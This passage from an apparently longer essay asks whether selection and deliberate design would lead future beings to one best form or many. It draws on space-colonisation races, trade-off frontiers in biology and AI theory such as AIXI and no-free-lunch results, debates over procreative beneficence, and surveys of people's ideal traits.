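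An agreement to stop racing requires rivals who want to stop, and Carlsmith points out that some might not. He imagines "locusts", beings that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Ben would be a little like a locust if he valued the implant in itself at 4 instead of 1. He would then get 1 if both lawyers had it and 0 if neither did, so he would have no reason to sign Ana's agreement, and she would be left with −2.

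The usual proposal is to prevent locusts from arising or to limit their growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some of this, but he finds the necessary control frightening because it could also end experiment and learning. How much control is worthwhile depends partly on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. One reader of the talk guesses that there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier, and that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defenders would win.

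### Racing first and living later

Good values may not be much of a handicap if beings who hold them can copy their rivals' methods. A being that values hobbies could work as hard as its rivals until the competition was over, and take up its hobbies afterward. Carlsmith calls the idea that such copying is always possible the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

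Suppose a civilisation gives each of its probes an extra instruction, to start building happy societies once there is nothing left to claim. This could slow the probes very little. If the added data slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, then after ten billion light years it would be one hundredth of a light year behind a rival without the instruction. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. If this strategy works, competition decides only what the probes are like, and the beings who build societies afterwards could choose any form they wanted.

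However, the civilisation would have to keep its purpose for billions of years while behaving exactly like beings who never had it. Error-checking can protect the wording of an instruction, but it may not protect the motives of the minds that carry it out. Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Decent beings may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and they may spend time reflecting while their rivals act. Locusts could burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster, but anyone who wanted to live in that galaxy would hesitate.

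Competition might even favour patience. Suppose two investors earn 5% a year. One spends 4% of her wealth annually and the other spends 1%, so their fortunes grow by 1% and 4%. If they start equal, the saver is about 19 times richer after a century and about two million times richer after five centuries. *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that if competition lasts long enough, the world should eventually contain organisations or beings that care about the distant future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that altruists might gain from this, since they are more willing than most people to spend less now so that more people can benefit later.

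But beings other than altruists can be patient too. Forethought notes that somebody could save for a million years to collect galaxies or to serve a mistaken ideology. Patience also takes time to give an advantage, and the most important decisions may come before then. Another Overcoming Bias post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, asks why today's large organisations save so much less than the theory predicts, even though they can outlive any person. Selection for patience would therefore favour beings that plan far ahead, but we could predict little else about them.

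### Civilisations that stay at home

The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would join a race at all. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use its resources as well as possible. He argues that life fills every available niche because natural selection acts on organisms that must compete to pass on their genes. Minds that no longer reproduce in this way would have lost the main motive for expansion, so he questions the usual assumption that civilisations will expand as life does.

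A compact civilisation would also avoid long delays in communication, and it would not soon run out of energy. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of the star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of a burnt-out star offers at least ten times as much. He thinks Hanson's burning commons almost proves that expansion is absurd, since any civilisation that foresaw that outcome would try to avoid it.

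This shows that many civilisations might prefer to stay at home, but selection doesn't depend on what most of them prefer. If 999 out of 1,000 civilisations stayed in their own systems and one spread across the galaxy, nearly all inhabited systems would belong to the one that spread. Ćirković suggests that the expanding civilisation's neighbours might contain it, which would again require them to coordinate.

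He also argues that we see no sign of galactic empires. This is weak evidence for city-states, because the sky would look equally empty if we were alone in the galaxy. It might even look much the same after a colonization race. Hanson designed his model partly to explain how a wave of colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left a lone, quiet oasis like ours.

### What makes selection produce one form or many

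Competition leads to a single form when every being competes for the same resources under the same conditions, and when a successful form earns just as much however common it becomes. Suppose that miners earn 12 units and designers earn 7, and that beings copy whichever form earns more. Eventually everyone is a miner. Now suppose that miners get in one another's way, so that each earns 12 − 10*x*, where *x* is the share of miners in the population. Miners earn more than designers when *x* is below one half, so their share grows, and less when *x* is above one half, so it shrinks. The population settles at half miners and half designers.

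Easy copying, common standards and fast communication favour a single form, because they let a design that succeeds in one place take over everywhere. Distance and varied surroundings favour many forms. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In such a cycle, the most common form would always be vulnerable to another, and the mixture might never stop changing.

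This kind of variety might not include any form that is good to have. Bostrom expects there could be niches for single modules, for vast colonies of them, and for minds about as complex as ours but built quite differently. Most of these need not threaten the hobbyists. He thinks the hobbyists could benefit from living among them, much as humans benefit from other species, as long as the newcomers did not reduce the total living space and resources available to minds that still enjoy their lives.

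## Can one design be best at everything?

An engineer with more freedom than evolution had might build a body that could beat Carlsmith's shark in water and his gorilla on land. If designers could make one form the best at every capacity, it would rank first however the capacities were weighted. If they can't, the best form depends on the weights and on how much improving one capacity weakens the others.

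### The trade-off frontier

A trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. A design with 5 units of understanding and 5 of companionship is off the frontier if designers could raise understanding to 6 without reducing companionship. Anyone who values both capacities can reject that design without deciding which matters more, but choosing between two designs on the frontier requires that decision.

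Suppose that a being's understanding, *a*, and companionship, *b*, satisfy *a*² + *b*² = 100 for every design on the frontier. These designs form a quarter circle from (10, 0), a pure scholar, to (0, 10), a pure companion. If both capacities have a weight of 0.5, the best design is balanced, at about (7.1, 7.1), with a weighted total of 7.1 compared with 5 for either specialist. If understanding has a weight of 0.8 and companionship 0.2, the best design moves to about (9.7, 2.4). Because the curve bulges outward, there is exactly one best design for each choice of weights.

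Suppose instead that the frontier is √*a* + √*b* = √10. It joins the same two specialists but bends inward, and the balanced design is only (2.5, 2.5). With equal weights, this design is worth 2.5 and each specialist is worth 5, so the two specialists tie for best. A frontier bends this way when capacities interfere with each other. Here, gaining the first unit of companionship lowers the scholar's understanding by more than 5 units, compared with about 0.05 on the quarter circle.

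| Frontier | Best with equal weights | Best with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Designs worth at least 90% of the best, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² = 100 | (7.1, 7.1) | (9.7, 2.4) | Everything from (9.4, 3.3) to (3.3, 9.4) |
| √*a* + √*b* = √10 | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (10, 0) | Only those with about 9 or more of one capacity and almost none of the other |

On the outward curve, one design is best, as the one-best view holds, but designs close to it are almost as good. Beings could follow their preferences over most of the curve and keep 90% of the value. On the inward curve, two very different specialists tie for best. This supports the many-good view, but only for two designs, and a weight of 0.51 on understanding would break the tie. The tie is more robust if a range of weights is reasonable, because the two specialists may then be on a par, like Ada and Bela.

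The result also depends on how the two goods combine. If a life is worth the square root of *a* × *b*, as in the perfectionist formula that rewards balance, both specialists on the inward curve score zero, and the balanced design becomes the single best with a score of 2.5.

### Trade-offs in living things

Nobody can yet plot the frontier for posthuman minds, but existing creatures offer some evidence about trade-offs. Nettle (2006), in *The evolution of personality variation in humans and other animals*, argues that each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) has both advantages and disadvantages for survival and reproduction. If no level of a trait is best everywhere, we shouldn't expect natural selection to make everyone alike.

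Extraversion is the clearest case. *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality* reports that extraverts have more children and more mating partners. But Nettle (2005) found that they were more likely to have been hospitalized for an accident or illness, and that extraverted women were more likely to expose their children to a stepparent. Whether neuroticism is useful may depend more on the surroundings. An anxious person notices threats sooner, which helps in a dangerous place and wastes effort in a safe one.

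This evidence is fairly weak. According to *The Gray Nine and Parallel Personality Patterns*, the links between personality and number of offspring are small and inconclusive. The Big Five may also be the wrong way to divide up personality. *Specialised minds* points out that they come from statistical analysis of descriptions that psychologists chose, and that these descriptions leave out some differences that matter for evolution. Even a real trade-off in reproductive success need not be a trade-off in how well life goes. Better medicine could prevent much of the harm from an extravert's accidents.

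Intelligence may work differently. One contribution to *evolutionary genetics commentaries and rejoinder* (2007) suggests that people differ in intelligence because it depends on thousands of genes that can mutate, but differ in personality because a trait's effect on survival varies and can even reverse. If so, an engineer might raise intelligence by repairing mutations without giving up anything else, at least within the human range.

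Biologists have stronger evidence about bodies. In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, Shoval and colleagues (2012) worked out which bodies should remain if natural selection removes any body that is worse at every task than some other body. They call the best body for a task that task's archetype, and assume that performance falls with distance from the archetype. With two tasks, the survivors should lie on the straight line between the two archetypes. Suppose the archetypes are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) on a chart of two traits. An animal at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first archetype and about 6.7 from the second. An animal at (4, 0) is 4 and 6 units away, so it does better at both tasks. With three tasks, the survivors should fill the triangle with the three archetypes at its corners.

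Several old data sets fit this prediction. The relative sizes of the molars of 29 rodent species fall roughly on a line, with herbivores at one end, carnivores at the other and omnivores in between. Five measurements of Darwin's finches lie almost entirely on a flat plane, where they form a triangle. Species near one corner probe for insects and nectar, those near another crush large hard seeds, and those near the third crush small soft ones. Shoval and colleagues tested the fit by comparing how tightly a triangle enclosed the real data with how tightly one enclosed randomly shuffled versions. For the finches and for leaf-cutter ants, fewer than one shuffled version in 10,000 fitted as well as the real data. The evidence from bats' wings is much weaker, because up to 3 in 100 shuffled versions fitted as well.

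The biologist Edelaar objected that the tests counted observations as independent when they were not, an error called pseudoreplication. *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality..."* (Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues, 2013) reports new tests that avoided this problem and still found strong support. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) relaxes the assumption about distance and shows that the shapes remain, though their edges usually curve a little. *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) reports another rough triangle in the body mass and lifespan of 2,105 warm-blooded species, with bats, shrews and whales near its corners.

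Physical or developmental constraints can also limit the shapes of animals, so a triangle alone doesn't prove that a trade-off produced it. Software such as *ParTIpy*, which infers an organism's tasks from the shape of the data, can't prove this either, because the method assumes that evolution has brought organisms to the frontier. Researchers have begun to apply the theory to minds. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype that optimizes learning from punishments* connects chronic pain to a pattern of brain activity that suits one kind of learning.

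If the theory is right, it supports part of each view. Most conceivable bodies never appear in nature, so good designs are rare. But the good ones form a line or a triangle, and which one is best depends on where the animal lives. For example, the best beak for an island with only large hard seeds is different from the best beak for an island with different food.

Knowing that capacities trade off is not enough to show whether the best form is balanced or extreme. The answer also depends on how performance falls with distance from each archetype. In an example with two archetypes 10 units apart, a specialist sits at one archetype and a generalist sits halfway between them. If performance at each task is 100 − *d*², where *d* is the distance from that task's archetype, the generalist scores 75 at each task, for a total of 150, and the specialist totals 100. If performance is instead 100/(1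 + *d*), which drops steeply at first, the generalist totals about 33 and the specialist about 109.

### Is any mind best at every problem?

Intelligence might escape this pattern because it helps with almost every task, but the "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out a best general intelligence. Suppose that after three sunny days, one forecaster predicts more sun and another predicts rain. If every sequence of sunny and rainy days is equally likely, both methods are right half the time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the theorems extend this result to all methods of learning and search. On average over all possible problems, a method that looks for the worst answer does as well as one that looks for the best.

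Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, does not think all problems are equally likely. He concludes that a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when problems are equally likely, all methods tie only if the set contains every problem that can be made by shuffling the values of another problem in it. Real landscapes have slopes that a climber can follow, and randomly shuffling their heights would destroy those slopes. Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

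Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one learner can do well at most real problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all random data is complex in this sense, and at most one random string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real data is much simpler, and they found that neural networks favour simple patterns too. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, and this bias was stronger in larger versions.

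Wolpert would rightly answer that a preference for simplicity is one more assumption about which problems arise, but Goldblum and colleagues have evidence for that assumption. The theorems therefore don't imply that posthumans must specialise. They also don't show that a general mind would be best at any particular problem, since a specialist with the same resources might still beat it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a preference for simplicity into a measure that ranks all possible minds. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. An agent's score is

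Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ*V*,

where *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sum covers all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can do only one fairly complex thing.

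The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an idealized agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it looks like a single best design that real minds could approximate.

However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or technically, on the reference machine. Suppose that describing a maze takes 3 bits in one language and describing a market takes 6. One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, and another earns the reverse. The first scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.116, and the second scores about 0.039. In a language where the market takes 3 bits and the maze 6, the scores swap. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly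 intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI is not guaranteed to recover from a bad choice of machine. A system that only makes predictions can recover because it sees its errors and corrects them, but an agent may never see the evidence it needs. They constructed a machine on which AIXI begins almost certain that any departure from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows the routine, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and never finds out that its belief is false. If the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones, and the routine gets only every third digit right, AIXI can end up with a third of them right, while random guessing would get about half.

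They concluded that an AIXI that uses one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. They also concluded that for any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a machine that stops a resource-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

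Leike and Hutter also proved that every agent is on the trade-off frontier if all computable environments count. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their choices diverge, rewards the first for ever and gives the second nothing. So neither agent can do at least as well as the other in every environment. The frontier therefore cannot rule out any mind until someone narrows the set of environments.

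These results do not show that sensible measures of intelligence disagree much in practice. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and a good definition of a natural machine might exclude them, but nobody has found such a definition. We could require that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, rejecting the appeal to simplicity as a basis for the measure.

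An agent can avoid the dependence on a machine by adding deliberate exploration to AIXI's method. It then eventually performs well on average in every computable environment, but to do so it must take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. More intelligence would not simply remove this trade-off between learning everything and staying safe.

### Would self-improving minds end up with one architecture?

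The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy nevertheless expects designs to converge. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy 2015), he considers programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves to become more intelligent and better at rewriting. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, several such programs would eventually reach it by different routes. They would then shorten their code to run faster, until each became the smallest program with that level of ability. They would all end up as nearly the same practical approximation of AIXI.

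Yampolskiy calls this a theorem but describes it as an intuition. He accepts that it may fail if intelligence has no limit, if several equally small programs reach the limit, or if the programs specialise in different environments. A short program also isn't necessarily fast, as Legg and Hutter note, and a mind that wanted speed might keep a large store of ready-made answers. And which program is smallest depends on the programming language, as AIXI's ranking does.

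Another passage of the same paper counts against the conjecture. Yampolskiy writes that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain in one area brings a loss in another. He asks how anyone could rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. If they can't be ranked, there may be no single best design for self-improving programs to reach. Even if such programs shared an architecture, they could still differ in body, memories, emotions and perhaps values.

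### Ways around a trade-off

More resources can overcome a particular trade-off. If a designer's budget grows so that the outward frontier becomes *a*² + *b*² = 400, the balanced design reaches about (14.1, 14.1) and beats the old scholar at scholarship. But a new scholar with 20 units also becomes possible, so the trade-off returns at a higher level. It disappears only for capacities with a ceiling. In checkers, which programs have solved, the ceiling is perfect play. If nothing above 14 units of understanding or companionship made life any better, no design could improve on the new balanced one.

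Size also involves a trade-off, because signals take longer to cross a larger mind. Light needs about 42 thousandths of a second to travel the width of the Earth, so a signal could cross an Earth-sized mind only about 24 times a second, compared with three billion times for a mind ten centimetres wide. Yampolskiy expects very large systems to pack their matter as densely as possible for this reason.

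A mind made of separate modules could use one for chess and another for poker. Goldblum and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea, in which a system tries many learning methods on part of its data and keeps whichever predicts the rest best. Choosing between methods had a small drawback, which better accuracy soon outweighed. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine future beings who assemble even their beliefs and values from exchangeable modules. They expect abundance to free these beings from competing over limited resources, leading to enormous variety. So even if technology made an all-round design possible, some beings might not adopt it.

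A being that could turn traits on and off would avoid many of the trade-offs in personality. It could be anxious in danger and calm in safety, and do better than people who are always anxious or always calm, as long as it recognised danger in time. Bacteria already do something similar. Shoval and colleagues analysed the activity of about 1,600 gene switches in *E. coli* as the bacteria grew and then ran short of food. The activity shifted along a line from mostly growth genes to mostly survival genes. Each bacterium can use both strategies over its life, but it cannot devote most of its proteins to both at once.

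Some limits are logical, so no technology could remove them. Bostrom points out that nobody can have both the ability to break any habit easily and the ability to form habits that are hard to break. The best compromise may be to choose, when forming each habit, how hard it will be to break. Traits that can be switched off have the same problem. If a being could turn off its loyalty whenever loyalty became inconvenient, it could not count on that loyalty to hold at those times. To have that kind of loyalty, it would have to give up some control over itself, and beings could reasonably disagree about how much to give up.

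### What would settle the point

Researchers could test for some trade-offs without waiting for posthumans. They could give different designs the same resources, measure them on the same tasks, and check whether one matches or beats the rest at every task. Shoval and colleagues propose a similar test in biology. A mutant that outperformed existing organisms at every task would refute their theory for that case.

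Machine learning offers partial evidence on this question. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a single type of neural network, the transformer, came to perform tasks that once needed separate methods. But two networks of the same type can learn different skills, so sharing a type does not make them one mind. A better test would compare one network trained on every task with equally large networks each trained on only one. If the general network performed at least as well on every task, those skills would not trade off against each other at that size.

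Such a result would still not settle how much each capacity adds to a good life. On the outward frontier, moving from (7.1, 7.1) to (9.4, 3.3) lowers a life's value by 10% if that value is the average of the two capacities, and by 21% if it is the square root of their product. Measuring the two designs more precisely would not show which formula is right.

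## Do people choose the same traits?

Beings who redesign themselves will have to decide how much understanding or companionship matters to them. They might all decide the same way, or they might choose very different forms. Parents who select embryos already face a small version of this choice, and philosophers disagree about whether conscientious parents would all choose the same kind of child.

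### The best child

In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle he called procreative beneficence. Parents who can choose among possible children should select the one with the best expected life, or one whose expected life is at least as good as the others'. The usual method is preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test their genes and transfer one to the womb. Savulescu later revised the principle with Guy Kahane. Under their 2009 version, which *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children* reproduces, people who have decided to have a child have a "significant moral reason" to select one whose life is expected to go "best or at least not worse than any of the others".

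The new wording weakens the principle, because stronger reasons can defeat a significant one. According to *From Abstinence to Assistance* (2025), Savulescu now treats the principle as a *pro tanto* duty, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. The new wording also allows for parity. Suppose one embryo would have Ada's life of mathematics, another would have Bela's life of music and friendship, and the two lives are on a par. The 2009 version permits choosing either embryo because neither life is worse than the other, while the 2001 version would permit neither choice because neither life is at least as good as the other.

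Choosing one embryo over another harms nobody, because the child who is born would not otherwise have existed. So any reason to prefer one embryo must be based on how good the resulting life would be.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that "best" is a maximising notion, so parents who all did as they should would choose the same kind of child. *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011) sets out the steps. If we can rank lives by their welfare, we can rank genomes by the welfare they would lead to in a given environment. Two genomes will rarely be exactly equal, and when they seem to be, it is usually because we lack information. Each environment therefore has a best genome. Ultraviolet light might make dark skin better near the equator and fair skin better near the poles, but parents in the same place should all want the same genes. The argument also applies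 to other people's embryos. If any clinic had a spare embryo with better prospects than a couple's own, that couple would have reason to implant it, and so would everyone else.

This is the one-best view applied to genes, and it has the same weakness, because the best genome might be only slightly better than the others. If the duty is only *pro tanto*, a couple's wish to raise their own biological child could easily outweigh a tiny gain in expected welfare. Parents could then go on having very different children without making a serious mistake.

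Parents might also aim for a child whose prospects are good enough. Sparrow points out that even excellent parents don't maximise their children's prospects. They don't spend all their spare income on their children's education, or teach them English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish to keep every opportunity open. But he thinks an advocate of enhancement cannot easily use this reply, because "good enough" needs a threshold. The only plausible one he can find is normal human capacities, and adopting it would remove the reason to enhance children beyond them.

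Sparrow (2015) reports in *Imposing genetic diversity* that Savulescu has since accepted that several embryos will often have equally good genomes. Sparrow thinks this makes the principle much more plausible but weakens the case for enhancement. He suspects that if most ordinary people's genomes are equally good, enhanced people's genomes would be no better. That doesn't follow if the genomes are on a par rather than exactly equal. Ada's improved life was better than her original one but still not better than Bela's. Similarly, each of many different genomes could have an enhanced version better than the original, and the enhanced versions could be as varied as the originals.

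### Can parents tell which child is best?

*The best possible child* (Parker, 2007) rejects procreative beneficence altogether, partly because the principle gives no clear answer about which of several possible lives is best. Savulescu replies that parents don't have to rank whole lives, only judge whether one feature, such as a gene linked to a disease, is better to have or to lack. He adds that they make this judgment in advance, based on probabilities. He compares a genetic test to a wheel of fortune, which is worth playing even with a small chance of winning, as long as playing costs little.

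This is a good reply about disease genes, but a rule that compares one feature at a time is unlikely to produce a population of clones. It would remove features that are clearly bad and leave the rest alone. The rule also works poorly for features that help in some ways and harm in others, as extraversion does on Nettle's account. Parents would have to weigh the benefits against the harms to call either embryo better.

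How parents should weigh traits depends on a theory of wellbeing. Savulescu considers hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and the idea that a child should have as open a future as possible, and he thinks parents would have reason to choose a familiar set of traits under any of them. Sparrow answers, much as Forethought does, that the theories lead to different choices once parents have enough control. A desire theorist, for instance, would have reason to select against ambition and curiosity.

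Savulescu's claim is more plausible for the modest choices available now. Parents who disagreed completely about how to live could all want intelligence, health and long life for their children, who might use these traits in very different ways.

### Would everyone have daughters?

In 2010 Sparrow applied his objection to sex. He argued that, setting aside the effects of sexism, girls have better prospects than boys because women live longer and only women can experience pregnancy and childbirth. Procreative beneficence would then favour a daughter for every couple. He meant this as a *reductio*, an argument that a principle must be wrong because it has an absurd consequence. In *Sexism and human enhancement* (2013), he adds that it doesn't matter which sex has better prospects. The expected welfare of boys and girls almost certainly differs at least slightly, so the principle must favour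 one or the other.

In *Resisting Sparrow's Sexy Reductio*, Douglas, Powell and colleagues (2010) dispute the evidence. Women's rights had expanded over the previous four decades, but their reported wellbeing had fallen, both in absolute terms and compared with men's. Douglas, Powell and colleagues also suggest, following Raz, that there may be no way to rank women's and men's lives.

Their best argument is that an advantage of being female would shrink as women became more common. A large surplus of women would make it harder for them to find suitable partners and weaken their bargaining power with men. To take invented numbers, suppose that when the share of girls among children is *g*, a girl's expected welfare is 82 − 20(*g* − 0.5) and a boy's is 80 + 20(*g* − 0.5). When half of all children are girls, a girl can expect 82 and a boy 80, so parents choose girls. When the share of girls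 reaches 55%, both can expect 81. If it rose any higher, boys would do better and parents would choose boys instead.

In this example, parents' own choices push the population towards the exact tie, much as miners and designers settled at equal earnings. Sparrow's argument treats the environment as fixed, but other people are part of every child's environment. Parents who cared only about their own child would still end up with a mixed population. The same process could preserve a variety of talents, since a gifted accountant has worse prospects when gifted accountants are common. It wouldn't preserve variation in traits that are just as good when everyone has them, such as freedom from a painful disease.

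Douglas and colleagues add that parents should consider other people's interests as well as the child's. They compare this to parents who choose a state school for the sake of society, even though a private one might give their child an advantage. Sparrow replies that one more daughter makes a negligible difference to the balance of the sexes, while the child's own prospects give parents an opposing moral reason. He also notes that nobody has explained how to weigh the two against each other. The lack of an explanation matters less if the child's prospects already favour the rarer sex.

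Sparrow has a stronger answer to the suggestion that male and female lives cannot be ranked. He asks why, in that case, we should be able to rank hearing and deaf lives, which many culturally Deaf people consider merely different. He suspects that advocates of enhancement are relying on what is normal without saying so. They would agree that a womb transplant benefits a woman born without a womb, but deny that a womb would benefit a man.

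Someone who believes in parity could answer without mentioning normality. One life is clearly better than another if it has everything good in the other and something more. Two lives may be on a par if each has a good that the other lacks. By this test, a man who gained the capacity for pregnancy and lost nothing would be better off, however unusual he was. Sparrow once suggested something similar, that the logic of enhancement leads to engineering every child to be a hermaphrodite. A designer who could combine the advantages of both sexes without losing anything might have no reason to keep them apart, but nobody knows whether such a combination would involve trade-offs. The test doesn't settle the dispute about deafness either, because many Deaf people would deny that a hearing life has everything good in theirs.

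### Would we impose variety?

Even if parents would all choose the same traits, society might have reason to stop them. The philosopher Chris Gyngell argued in 2012 that governments might need to restrict genetic enhancement so that at least some people's descendants could flourish under whatever conditions arise. A population of nearly identical people might, for example, contain nobody who could resist a new disease. Savulescu himself has said that a world full of clones would be boring. The disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson goes further and argues for conserving disability. She thinks that unusual bodies give rise to distinctive stories and ways of knowing, and that living with disability teaches people to be flexible and sympathise with one another.

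Differences in how people think could also help a group find the truth. Suppose five people vote on questions with two possible answers. Each is right 70% of the time, and because they think differently, their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. Five people who are each right 80% of the time, but think so alike that they always make the same mistakes, will be right only 80% of the time as a group. The varied group does better, although each of its members is a worse judge. Real people's errors are never fully independent, and even clones would have different experiences, so the true advantage would be smaller.

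Sparrow tests the value of variety by asking whether people would introduce it where it was missing. He adapts the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect bias towards the status quo. One of his stories is set in 2131, when every child born for a century has had the same cloned genome. They are healthy and cheerful, with blue eyes, perfect teeth and an IQ of 160. Rebel scholars plan to raid the clone banks and substitute a mixture of embryos. The new children would have long, happy lives, but most would be slightly worse off than the clones, perhaps because they were moodier or burned more easily in the sun.

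Many readers may side with the rebels. But Sparrow tells another story with the same structure, in which a mysterious event has almost eliminated conditions such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis, and a group of bioethicists wants to restore them by putting a chemical in the water supply. The chemical would only change which children people conceived, without harming any existing embryo. Sparrow then imagines a government that creates a few people whose lives are barely worth living, because their presence makes everybody else kinder and happier. He finds this repugnant even if total and average welfare rise, because the government would be using these people to benefit others. He argues that if we reject this plan, we should be wary of the other two, and also of restricting genetic selection in order to preserve existing variety.

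A similar complaint applies to the best mix, six explorers and four scholars. For the sake of the whole population, a planner who created it would give four beings lives worth 8 when they could have had lives worth 10.

Garland-Thomson might reply that there is a difference between conserving what history has produced and deliberately creating it. Sparrow has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it comes close to endorsing the bias that the test is meant to detect. The existing range of disabilities is itself partly a product of better medicine, diet and public health.

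Sparrow's test is more persuasive against variety that gives some people worse lives than against variety in general. The story of the clones assumes that one genome is best and the others are slightly worse. If many very different lives were on a par, the rebels could choose a mixture of them and nobody would have a worse life than anybody else. Sparrow doubts that differences too trivial to affect welfare could make the world much more interesting, but Ada's and Bela's lives differ in almost everything that affects welfare, and a careful judge still finds neither better. Someone who accepts the many-good view can therefore value variety without accepting that some people will have worse lives, which the one-best view usually requires.

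### What people want for themselves

*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys that asked people what they would choose if nothing stood in their way. The first covered 2,392 people in nine regions, and the second covered 6,239 people in 27 nations. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They also gave their ideal IQ, and their ideal lifespan with and without a magic pill that would keep them young.

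Most people didn't want the maximum. In the first survey, the average ideal scores clustered between 70 and 80 out of 100. More than a third of participants chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose happiness with no sadness at all. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers replaced a few enormous answers with 228, which they gave as the highest IQ ever recorded. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill that gave eternal youth. Only 29% of those offered the pill wanted to live for ever.

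These answers look more like Agar's moderate enhancement than posthumanity. The median answer, 120 years, is just below his benchmark of 122. But a large minority wanted to live for ever, and if everyone lived as long as they wanted, nearly everybody alive a few centuries later might belong to that minority or descend from it.

The second survey shows how answers varied between countries.

| Country | Average ideal for the five traits (0–100) | Average ideal IQ | Median ideal lifespan | Median with eternal youth |
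|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 70 | 123 | 85 | 100 |
| India | 76 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Mexico | 84 | 130 | 85 | 110 |
| South Korea | 64 | 132 | 88 | 100 |
| Spain | 81 | 130 | 90 | 500 |
| United States | 81 | 134 | 95 | 250 |

Hornsey and colleagues predicted more modest ideals in cultures influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, which often treat good and bad experiences as inseparable. In the first survey, people from these cultures chose ideal levels averaging 74 on the five traits, compared with 80 elsewhere, and an ideal IQ about 8 points lower. The differences were reliable but small. After allowing for age, income, education, politics and sex, culture accounted for only about 4% of the remaining variation in ideals for the five traits. The two groups' ideals for society, such as its levels of equality and crime, did not reliably differ.

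Individuals differed far more than cultures did. The standard deviation of the ideal IQs was 25 points, while test designers set the scale so that actual IQs have a standard deviation of 15. Taken literally, intelligence would vary more than it does now if everyone could choose it. That is some evidence that free choice leads to variety, but part of the spread must come from people who misunderstood the scale or answered carelessly. The questionnaire may also have influenced the average, because it included a diagram that labelled 130 "above average" and 160 "exceptionally gifted".

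IQ also measures people against one another, so an ideal of 123 may reflect a wish to be cleverer than most people rather than to reach a particular level of ability. If everybody gained 23 points, the average person would still be no cleverer than those around them, and might want another 23. The modest ideals in the survey therefore can't show where people would stop once everyone could choose.

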